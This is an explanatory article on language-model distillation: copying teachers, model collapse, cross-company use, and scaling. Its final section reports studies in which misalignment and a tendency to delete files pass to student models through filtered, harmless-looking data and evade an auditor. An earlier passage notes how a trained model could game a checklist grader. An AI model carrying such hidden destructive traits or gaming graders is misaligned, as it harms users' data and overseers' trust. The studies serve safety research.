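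Real online tools limit the number of requests and often fail under heavy use, so the *K2-Horizon* team had a language model simulate them for one of its datasets. The simulator reads a tool's documentation and the history of the simulation, checks that the agent's call has the right arguments, and writes a plausible result. This is inexpensive, but the student may also learn the simulator's mistakes about how the tools behave. *TOUCAN* (2025) instead provides 1.5 million examples from real tool servers, and *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) derives trajectories from ordinary text without predefined tools.

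The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives some evidence that simulation works. Solar Open's developers generated tasks at three levels of difficulty, the hardest requiring the agent to recover from errors. After training on this simulated data alone, without dedicated reinforcement learning, their model scored 60 points on Tau²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents. A language model also simulates the test's customers, so the score may partly reflect training with that kind of customer.

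### Teachers that only grade

For long answers to open questions, developers often use a model's grades as the reward. Thinking Machines Lab used two graders for Inkling. One compared each response with a checklist of what a good answer should contain, which the model being trained could exploit by listing many plausible facts that might match items on it. The other searched the web to verify each factual claim and penalised those that failed the check.

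Grades transfer the judge's preferences to the student even if the student never trains on a word the judge wrote. Reinforcement learning commonly includes a penalty for drifting away from the student's starting behaviour. With that penalty, the best outcome for an answer y to a given prompt is

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(r(y)/β),

where r(y) is the judge's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a student answers a medical question bluntly 80% of the time and cautiously 20% of the time. The judge scores the cautious answer one point higher, and β is 0.5. The cautious answer's weight rises by a factor of e², or 7.4, and its share goes from 20% to 65%. A judge that preferred flattery or a particular political slant would pass that on in the same way.

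A search of the student's training data would find none of the judge's text, because the student wrote every answer. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of this kind of transfer, using Claude to grade answers. In September 2026 Anthropic described further cases in which outsiders used frontier models to evaluate other models' responses, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

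### Does model-written data ruin models?

Distillation would be self-limiting if training on synthetic data made models steadily worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each later model on the output of the one before it. Quality fell over the generations, and rare material tended to disappear first.

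Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose a phrase appears in one in a thousand of the items a model writes, and the next model learns only from a sample of 1,000 items. The chance that the phrase is missing from the sample is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If it is missing, the next model cannot learn it, and neither can its successors.

In this set-up, each generation's data replaced the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that developers keep their old data and add to it, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They analysed both cases for linear regression. If data is replaced, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten it is ten times as large as after one. If data accumulates, the k-th batch is 1/k of the data, and its noise adds 1/k² as much squared error as the first batch's. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … reaches 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds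 π²/6, about 1.64. Their experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same contrast. Shumailov and colleagues had already found that keeping 10% of the original data left only minor degradation.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion, partly because they used a stricter definition of collapse. In their regression model, even a small fixed share of flawed synthetic data eventually stops additional data from improving the result. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proof that the error stays bounded, since a bounded error can still stop falling. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested language models trained on a single round of synthetic data. With a large data budget, a mix of one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds natural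 text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than natural text alone. Textbook-style synthetic text did worse on its own, and mixtures containing it showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts.

I don't think this gives a provider much protection.

A distiller typically collects one round of answers from a stronger teacher, filters them, and uses them to train a student that has already learned from human text. Model collapse is a bigger danger for someone who trains each model on its predecessor's unfiltered output and discards the original data. But a student can still lose rare knowledge in a single round if the distiller's prompts don't cover it.

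### Using other companies' models

Some developers openly report using a competitor's or a foreign company's model. As The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* relates, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents in November 2026. It found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into industry. Three of its examples show different parts of the pipeline:

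- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They assembled 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them.
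- In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several agents on programming problems. The plans helped train a smaller model to organise such work.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that training on a model's answers is attractive because a team can keep the answer to one expensive query and train on it again. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Defense News, 2026) presents an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. In one, researchers in a Chinese military unit had GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a domestic model on the summaries, so that the model could run entirely inside military networks.

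These papers are good evidence that the practice exists, because the researchers describe their own work and had little reason to falsely claim that they used a foreign model as a teacher. They are weaker evidence about commercial products. For example, a paper describing a Qwen model trained on GPT-4o's answers doesn't establish that Alibaba used the same data in the Qwen models it released.

At least one American company has also trained on data from a Chinese model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines Lab had used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the final training phase of its model Inkling. The company's announcement confirms this and specifies that, after pretraining, it ran an initial round of supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data from "open-weights models including Kimi K2.5". That round took a small fraction of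 the compute, most of which went to reinforcement learning. It may still have influenced the model more than that share suggests, since it set the behaviour from which reinforcement learning started.

Moonshot publishes K2.5's weights, so this case involved no secret model. Inkling's weights are also public, and Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) recommends Inkling in turn as a teacher. The suggested method matches the logits of a teacher and student that divide text into different tokens, which removes one restriction of basic soft-target distillation.

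### What developers leave out

Inkling's formal documents are less informative than its announcement. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists "synthetically generated or augmented" data among the sources but names no teacher model. The company's *Training Data Documentation* confirms that the company uses synthetic data but gives neither the amount nor the method. In *Inkling*, a post on his weblog, Willison (2026) found "almost nothing of interest" in that document. The announcement's word "including" also leaves open which other models supplied data.

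Such gaps are common. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that the reports on Qwen3, LongCat, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2 all make synthetic data central to reinforcement learning for agents. None of the developers released the datasets or described in detail how they made them. This limited how much the researchers could use that work to refine their own method, and made it hard to compare their method with stronger ones.

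If a developer doesn't mention a teacher model, that is only weak evidence that it didn't use one. Developers who broke a provider's terms have a reason to hide it, and others may not know, because text scraped from the web can contain unlabelled model outputs. Even a full list of teachers wouldn't show how much each one contributed. Measuring that requires training the same student with and without the teacher's data, and product announcements rarely include such a comparison.

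## Experiments on how much a student model learns

Measuring how much a student has learned takes three scores on the same test: the teacher's, the student's after distillation, and the student's before it. A convenient summary is the share of the gap that distillation closed:

share closed = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before).

If the teacher scores 80% and distillation takes the student from 30% to 70%, the student has closed 40 points of a 50-point gap, or 80% of it. If a developer reported only the teacher's score and the student's final score, readers couldn't tell how much distillation helped, because the student might have scored 65% without it.

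### Copying answers

The first copies of OpenAI's chat models were cheap and looked very good. For *Alpaca* (2023), Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues paid OpenAI less than $500 to generate 52,000 instructions and answers with its model text-davinci-003. They then fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-weight LLaMA model on this data in three hours, for less than $100. Five students on the team compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which. The Alpaca model won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

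With only 179 comparisons, the teacher's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 57%. The judges had also built Alpaca, and they used single requests for things like emails and social media posts. Outside this test, the team found that Alpaca often made up facts, apparently more often than its teacher. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although the capital changed in 1974.

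LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes a copy of ChatGPT that its developers made without buying any answers. They collected about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a website called ShareGPT, and spent about $300 fine-tuning the 13-billion-weight LLaMA model on them. GPT-4 then scored answers to 80 questions from Vicuna and other chatbots, and Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's.

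The developers called this evaluation "non-scientific", and their own figures support that description. Vicuna's total ranged from 638 to 704 points depending on which chatbot GPT-4 was comparing it with. LLaMA, which had no training as a chatbot, scored 513 against Vicuna's 694, or 74%, which makes Vicuna's 92% much less impressive.

### Style and ability

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such copies more thoroughly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion on up to 150 million tokens of public ChatGPT conversations. About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, again without knowing which was which, and rated around 70% of the students' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming,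 the students did no better than before the training, and sometimes did worse.

To explain this, the researchers measured style separately from content. They had ChatGPT answer each prompt twice, to show how closely even a perfect copy would match its first answer. The student with the most training data had learned nearly all of the style that their measures could detect. When ChatGPT's first answer contained a list, its second answer also did in 83% of cases, the student's in 81% and plain LLaMA's in 13%. The length of the student's answers tracked ChatGPT's almost as closely as the second answers did, and GPT-4 judged 98% of the student's answers authoritative in tone, the same share as for ChatGPT.

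The student's style misled the raters. In one example, the student explained the difference between two reinforcement learning methods in ChatGPT's usual format, with an opening paragraph, a list and a summary, but the explanation was wrong. Crowd workers who didn't know the subject would have had to check each claim to notice. The researchers had also left out programming prompts, where mistakes are easy to expose, because crowd workers couldn't judge the answers reliably. Using GPT-4 as the judge didn't solve the problem, since it produced the same trends.

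Narrower copying worked better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, modeled on a test called Natural Questions, and trained separate student models on them. The table gives their scores on that test.

| Student | Before | After ChatGPT conversations | After 6,000 factual questions | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 |
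| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 |

The factual questions closed 36% of the gap for the smaller student and 64% for the larger one. Six thousand answers can hardly have supplied the facts for a test that covers all of Wikipedia, so the students probably learned mainly to give short, direct answers from what they already knew.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the base model limited how well the student performed. Training on more conversations barely changed the scores, while using a larger base model raised them substantially. The conversations amounted to roughly a thousandth of the text used in pretraining, too little to fill the gaps in a student's knowledge. Training a student to state facts it doesn't know may also teach it to guess. The researchers noted that they had used only supervised fine-tuning and simple data collection, and that ChatGPT might have seen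 some of the test questions during its own training. They also expected copying to be easy for a group whose base model was as good as the original's.

### Copying reasoning

By 2025 the base models were much better, and some teachers wrote long reasoning traces before they answered. DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), to train a family of smaller students. *AraReasoner* (2025) lists those based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which have between 1.5 and 32 billion weights. DeepSeek built R1 from a model with 671 billion weights.

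Copying R1 took 800,000 examples, but Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tried to train a student on only a thousand. They compared their student with DeepSeek's and others on three tests. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from a competition for strong school students, MATH500 has 500 competition problems of varying difficulty, and GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions on which people with doctorates in the subject score about 70%. All the students in the table have 32 billion weights and learned only by supervised fine-tuning.

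| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before distillation | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, made to think longer | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's R1 student | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, teacher of s1 | – | 60.0 | not tested | not tested |
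| R1, teacher of Bespoke-32B and DeepSeek's student | – | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

DeepSeek's student closed 86% of the gap between the ordinary Qwen model and R1 on AIME, 77% on MATH500 and 58% on GPQA. It came close to R1 in mathematics despite being about a twentieth of the size. The GPQA figure may be lower because the test requires remembering a lot of science, and a small model has less room for facts.

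The s1 team began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Gemini write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They discarded badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the rest they drew 1,000 examples across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about seven GPU hours, which would cost around $20 at an assumed $3 per GPU hour.

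The two rows for s1 show its scores with and without budget forcing. When the student is about to stop reasoning, this technique blocks the marker that would end the trace and adds the word "Wait", and the student often goes on to check its work. Budget forcing doesn't come from the teacher, so the AIME score without it, 50.0, is the fairer measure of what the student copied. That score closes 70% of the gap to Gemini. With budget forcing, the student closes 90% and scores one problem below Gemini.

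The team selected the thousand examples from 59,000 that Gemini had already answered, so the whole experiment needed many more than a thousand answers. A model trained on a thousand examples picked at random scored only 36.7 on AIME. Training on all 59,000 gave a score of 53.3, within the margin of error of the score from the selected thousand, but took 394 GPU hours. Someone who copied this recipe would save computing time but not queries to the teacher.

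Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used even fewer examples. They fine-tuned the same Qwen model on carefully chosen solutions to 817 difficult problems, selected from a pool of tens of millions. Its AIME score rose from 16.5 to 57.1, and its MATH500 score from 79.4 to 94.8. The starting AIME score is ten points lower than in the s1 study, although the model is the same. Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts at each problem, while the s1 team used one. Differences like this make it unsafe to compare scores between the two papers.

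LIMO's solutions came from people, R1 and several other models, so it is not a copy of one teacher. A smaller experiment in the same paper tests copying from a single teacher more directly. Ye and colleagues trained the Qwen model only on R1's solutions to 500 past AIME problems. It scored 51.5 on AIME 2024, and about 16 points lower when trained on R1's solutions to 500 easier problems. They also varied the quality of the solutions while keeping the problems the same. The model scored about 15 points higher on AIME when trained on well-explained solutions with frequent checks than when trained on bare lists of steps.

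*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) isolates the effect of including written working in the training data. Jiang had the open model Qwen3-14B answer 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general writing, then trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the full responses and another on the same responses with the working removed. The first copy scored 67.8% on MATH500 and the second 31.4%. Removing the working didn't reduce the score for programming, where the finished code contains most of the information. The paper gives no score for the student before distillation, so the experiment can't show whether either copy improved. Part of the 36-point difference may come from harm to the second copy, which learned to give answers without working them out.

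### New ability or existing ability

A thousand examples seem far too few to teach a model mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the student had already seen a lot of reasoning during pretraining and that fine-tuning "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI*, a 2026 restatement of the s1 work, also describes the ability as latent in the pretrained weights. On this view, the traces mainly teach the student to work at length, check its steps and start again when something goes wrong.

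Three results support this explanation. The s1 team's grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in the training set correct, yet the student improved greatly, so the correctness of the answers can't have mattered much. Increasing the data from 1,000 examples to 59,000 added little. The benefit also depended heavily on the student's pretraining. Ye and colleagues trained an older Qwen model of the same size and design on the same 817 examples, and it scored only 10.0 on AIME and 60.4 on MATH500. Its successor was pretrained on more and better mathematics and code. Gudibande and colleagues had also found, two years earlier, that the base model was important.

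The argument that students gain new ability from distillation rests partly on results from larger datasets. Bespoke-32B and DeepSeek's student both learned from R1, but DeepSeek's student trained on 800,000 examples rather than 17,000 and scored nine points higher on AIME. The two datasets differed in content as well as size, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of quantity. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether a thousand examples could ever match the larger set.

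Another way to separate the explanations is to give the model many attempts at each problem. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average, its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Training that raised its success rate to 50% would greatly improve pass@1, even though the model could already solve the problem occasionally. If the trained model also solves problems that it had failed in hundreds of attempts before training, that looks more like new ability.

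*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports such an increase. In tests on small open models, distillation alone usually gave lower accuracy than reinforcement learning on the same questions, but it raised pass@k more when k was large. This is evidence, though not decisive, against the view that traces only make existing solutions more likely. A model that seems to have gained a new ability may already have been able to produce such solutions, but very rarely. A solution with a one-in-a-million chance would almost never appear in a few hundred attempts.

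The two explanations probably apply to different parts of what a student learns. A capable student can learn a habit such as checking its work from a few hundred traces, but it needs many more examples to learn facts and unfamiliar methods. The habit is therefore harder for a provider to protect. If a trace has 10,000 tokens of four bytes each, the 59,000 traces collected for s1 would take up 2.4 gigabytes, and the selected thousand would take up 40 megabytes. Developing the teacher's way of reasoning may have taken a large reinforcement learning run, but a distiller with a good base model doesn't have to repeat it.

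### A scaling law for distillation

These experiments compare a handful of students. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights, on up to 512 billion tokens, to find a formula for how well a student will do. They used web text in English and gave the student the teacher's full probabilities for every next token. Their measure is the loss on new text, where lower is better. The formula is

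L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁·f₁) · (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ.

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. N_S is the number of weights in the student, and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of text. The researchers fitted the remaining constants to their experimental results, and the formula predicted losses to within about 1%.

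The teacher's size and training data don't appear in the formula because they affect the student only through the teacher's loss. The last factor shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, so the student's loss approaches the teacher's. The middle factors determine how hard the teacher is to imitate. A stronger teacher can be harder to imitate and therefore produce a worse student.

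When the teacher is far better than the student could become on its own, the square bracket is close to 1, which leaves L_T plus a term that grows as L_T falls. To show the shape of the curve with invented numbers, suppose the bracket stays at 1, c₀ is 2, and the last factor is 4 for a small student and 1 for a larger one.

| Teacher's loss | Small student's loss | Larger student's loss |
|---|---|---|
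| 2.5 | 3.14 | 2.66 |
| 2.0 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 3.28 | 1.94 |

The small student does best with the middle teacher. Improving the teacher's loss from 2.0 to 1.5 lowers the student's loss by 0.5, but the better teacher is harder to imitate, which raises the student's loss by 0.78. The larger student benefits from the best teacher. In the real experiments, Busbridge and colleagues found that the student's predictions moved further from the teacher's as the teacher improved, until the student stopped benefiting from the improvement. They call this the capacity gap. It depends on training as well as size, so more training tokens can make a strong teacher useful to a student that couldn't learn much from it before.

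Distillation used computing power more efficiently than ordinary training only when the student's token or computing budget was below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher already existed or had other uses. With enough data, ordinary training always caught up. A developer who had to train a teacher just to produce one student would have got a better student by using the same computing power to train it directly.

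Someone who distils another company's model meets the second condition without paying for the teacher's training. The scaling law is only a rough guide for them, because it describes pretraining on the teacher's full probabilities, while an API customer usually buys text and uses it to fine-tune an already pretrained model. The capacity gap is a reason to test several teachers before buying many answers from the strongest one.

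### Results from on-policy distillation

Distillation becomes much more effective when the teacher can score every token of the student's own attempts. Alibaba's 2025 report on its Qwen3 models compares this method, called on-policy distillation, with reinforcement learning. Both runs started from the same model with 8 billion weights, which had already trained on text from a larger model and scored 55.0 on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 in 1,800.

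Before either run, the model could already solve 90.0% of the AIME problems within 64 attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning left this figure unchanged, and on-policy distillation raised it to 93.3%. This agrees with Javaheri and colleagues' result for ordinary distillation, but the increase is one problem out of 30.

Thinking Machines Lab reported a similar benefit later in 2025. Its student scored about 60% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts, and about 70% after roughly 150 steps of additional training with on-policy distillation.

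These results don't extend to customers who receive only text, because the method needs the teacher's token-by-token scores. It is also hard to predict how far the method will scale. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Busbridge and colleagues' scaling law assumes a fixed collection of text, whereas in on-policy training the text changes as the student learns.

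### Outside the copied domain

A student can improve on the tasks its examples cover and get worse on others. LLaMA's scores on Natural Questions fell after it was trained on ChatGPT's conversations. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between the chatty training data and the short answers the test requires.

Ye and colleagues tested for this more broadly. Their 817 training problems were all mathematical and contained no Chinese, so they also tested the model on Chinese exams and two tests that include other sciences. For comparison, they trained the same Qwen model on OpenThoughts, a set of 114,000 problems in mathematics, science, programming and puzzles, with solutions written by R1.

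| Test | Before | After 114,000 R1 solutions | After LIMO's 817 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.5 | 50.2 | 57.1 |
| Chinese mathematics league | 27.3 | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| Chinese college entrance examination | 72.1 | 63.2 | 81.0 |
| Chinese primary school mathematics | 56.7 | 39.0 | 76.2 |
| Minerva, undergraduate science and mathematics | 41.2 | 41.1 | 44.9 |
| GPQA | 48.0 | 42.9 | 66.7 |

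LIMO's gains carried over to Chinese and to GPQA, but were small on Minerva. Its average across all ten tests rose by 22.9 points. The 40.5 points in the paper's abstract match LIMO's lead over a student that got worse after training on a different dataset. Most of the tests outside the training domain are still mathematics, so they are limited evidence about other subjects.

The student trained on OpenThoughts improved nearly as much as LIMO on AIME and the Chinese league, but it gained only about one point on MATH500, compared with LIMO's 15. It also lost nearly 18 points on primary school problems and five on GPQA. Training on R1's traces doesn't inevitably cause such losses, since DeepSeek's own student did well on GPQA. Ye and colleagues trained the OpenThoughts student themselves as a rival to LIMO, and may have put less effort into optimizing it. A developer who tested it only on AIME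 would still have missed the losses.

All these scores come from questions that a model answers in one reply. An agent that repairs a large program or researches a market may take hundreds of steps, and small differences between teacher and student can matter much more over that many steps. Suppose the teacher gets 99.9% of steps right and the student 99%, and any error ruins the task. Over 200 steps, the teacher succeeds 82% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰) and the student 13% (0.99²⁰⁰). Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the true difference may be smaller. But the student also has to learn how to recover from its mistakes, and a teacher that seldom makes the same ones will provide few examples. High scores in mathematics are therefore weak evidence that a student can replace its teacher in long agentic work.

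### How closely students have copied their teachers

The table below collects the single-teacher results. On AIME, solving one more or one fewer problem changes s1's share of the gap by ten percentage points, so only large differences between the shares mean much.

| Student and source | Teacher | Examples | Test | Before → after (teacher) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, Taori and colleagues | text-davinci-003 | 52,000 | Blind comparison by its makers | 90 wins to the teacher's 89 | unknown |
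| Vicuna, LMSYS | ChatGPT | 70,000 conversations | Ratings by GPT-4 | 638 points to the teacher's 693 | unknown |
| LLaMA 13B, Gudibande and colleagues | ChatGPT | public conversations | Natural Questions | 20 → 15 (31) | none |
| LLaMA 13B, Gudibande and colleagues | ChatGPT | 6,000 | Natural Questions | 20 → 27 (31) | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Ye and colleagues | R1 | 500 | AIME 2024 | 16.5 → 51.5 (not tested) | unknown |
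| s1, Muennighoff and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000, chosen from 59,000 | AIME 2024 | 26.7 → 50.0 (60.0) | 70% |
| Bespoke-32B, in Muennighoff and colleagues | R1 | 17,000 | AIME 2024 | 26.7 → 63.3 (79.8) | 69% |
| DeepSeek's 32B student, in Muennighoff and colleagues | R1 | 800,000 | AIME 2024 | 26.7 → 72.6 (79.8) | 86% |
| DeepSeek's 32B student, in Muennighoff and colleagues | R1 | 800,000 | GPQA Diamond | 49.0 → 62.1 (71.5) | 58% |

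## Experiments on hidden traits and lost safeguards

A distiller who buys a teacher model's answers about programming may also copy the teacher's other habits. Some of these, such as tone, are visible in the text, but others may be hidden. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from text that shows no sign of it. In one experiment, a student trained only on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls came to prefer owls too. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, note that misalignment, such as a tendency to give harmful advice, also passed to students through a misaligned teacher's numbers, code and reasoning traces.

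### Passing on a trait through harmless data

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the animal experiment with Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B. They instructed the model to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 examples. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these examples, without the instruction about the animal, and asked it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" Before training, 8.9% of the model's answers mentioned wolves. After training on numbers from the model told to love wolves, the share ranged from 1.0% to 50.4% across ten training settings. A love of dolphins didn't transfer in any setting.

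One proposed explanation is that some words and numbers are linked inside a model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a case in which raising the probability of "owl" also raised that of "087", and showing the model "087" could make it favour owls. A teacher that favours owls might therefore write "087" slightly too often, and a student that learned to do the same would shift towards owls. A filter for animal words would not remove these numbers.

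Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much of the trait can be passed on through the frequencies of the numbers. They counted how often the teacher began its sequences with each number, then generated artificial sequences by drawing numbers at random in those proportions. In Pythia, a family of small open models, these sequences passed on 40–92% as much of the preference as the teacher's own. In another family, OLMo, they passed on only 5–36%. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers sharply weakened the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so their order seems to matter more in some models than in others.

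Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tried the experiment with a dangerous trait. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to delete files and accounts, then had it plan safe tasks such as writing reports. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "erase", and trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest. Given 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, this student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The 35.5% figure is an imprecise average of three training runs, which gave 60%, 9% and 38%.

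Some of this increase came from the brevity of the teacher's plans rather than a preference for deletion, because a student that imitates very short plans commits to an action immediately. To measure this effect, Dang and colleagues trained a comparison teacher on the same tasks with reversible actions. Its student chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials. In another test, the agents could investigate before acting, and their actions took effect. The deletion-favoring teacher's student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the comparison student and 6.4% for the original model. Having another model audit the filtered plans removed only one of 1,200 and didn't weaken the transfer. But the deletion-favoring teacher's student still mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to delete things.

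### Why the trait can pass

Cloud and colleagues proved that this kind of transfer is to be expected when student and teacher share an initialisation, meaning that they start from the same weights. The version below follows the outline in Zhang and Chen's *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026). Call the shared starting weights θ₀. Training gives the teacher its trait by moving its weights a small distance to θ₀ + Δ. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output on the distiller's prompts changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

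δ = η · JᵀJΔ,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying the two movements entry by entry and adding up the products shows whether they point the same way:

Δ · δ = η · ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. The student moves partly in the teacher's direction, or doesn't move at all if the teacher's change has no effect on these outputs. A small enough step therefore can't take the student further from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about.

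Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and 2a + b measures its liking for owls. A training step that increases this liking changes the weights by Δ = (2, 1). The numbers the model writes depend on a + b, which rises by 3. A student with the old weights then trains to match the new numbers. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, one step raises each of its weights by 0.3, so its liking for owls rises by 0.9, even though its training data never mentioned owls.

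The proof covers only one small step, but real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines a whole training run. The networks had ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three more with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same weights and learned to match only the three meaningless outputs, on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of digits, compared with 10% for guessing. At most steps, its training had pushed it very slightly towards digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each push, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the three outputs as well as before.

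Ordinary outputs can hide a trait much better than this. Zhang and Chen trained networks on digits and pictures of clothing, then taught each network, as the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the teacher's weights before that lesson and copied only its outputs for digits. Two convolutional networks, a common design for images, passed on practically none of the confusion. A very small network of a simpler design passed on about 41% of it, and wider networks of that design passed on less. The theorem rules out a first step away from the teacher, but it doesn't guarantee that a noticeable amount of the trait will pass to the student.

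### When the base models differ

A rival normally trains its own base model or starts from an open one, so its student doesn't share the teacher's starting weights. In the toy example, another model's liking for owls might depend on a − 2b instead, so raising both weights by 0.3 would reduce it by 0.3. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a similar explanation for large models. The teacher's internal structure turns a preference into a pattern of numbers, and the student needs the same structure to turn the pattern back into the preference. Cloud and colleagues' experiments supported this, since the effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models.

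Later experiments found that some of the effect survives. Tang and colleagues trained many students on numbers generated by teachers with a strong preference for an animal, and control students on numbers generated by ordinary models. They counted the students whose preference for the animal exceeded that of every control. The last column of the table covers only those students, so it overstates the typical effect.

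| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can pass between models with different initialisations, but the transfer is usually weak. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's command of language. On-policy distillation was more reliable. It passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, but it needs scores that customers who receive only text don't get.

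Dang and colleagues also tried their deletion experiment with a Llama teacher and a Qwen student. The student chose a destructive action first in 25.5% of trials, up from 16.2% before training. I wouldn't read much into this increase, because one of the three runs ended far below the starting rate, and in the Llama experiments a student had gained 15 points even when its teacher was trained on random harmless tasks.

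The training method also matters, although researchers disagree about how much. Nief and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when the addition had an intermediate rank, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The student that named wolves in 50.4% of answers did so in only 12.9% when they removed the prompt it had seen in training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports no effect from training all the weights of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Tang and colleagues did get a transfer by training all the weights of a Pythia model with 160 million weights. LoRA is evidently not essential, but the effect looks fragile in larger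 models.

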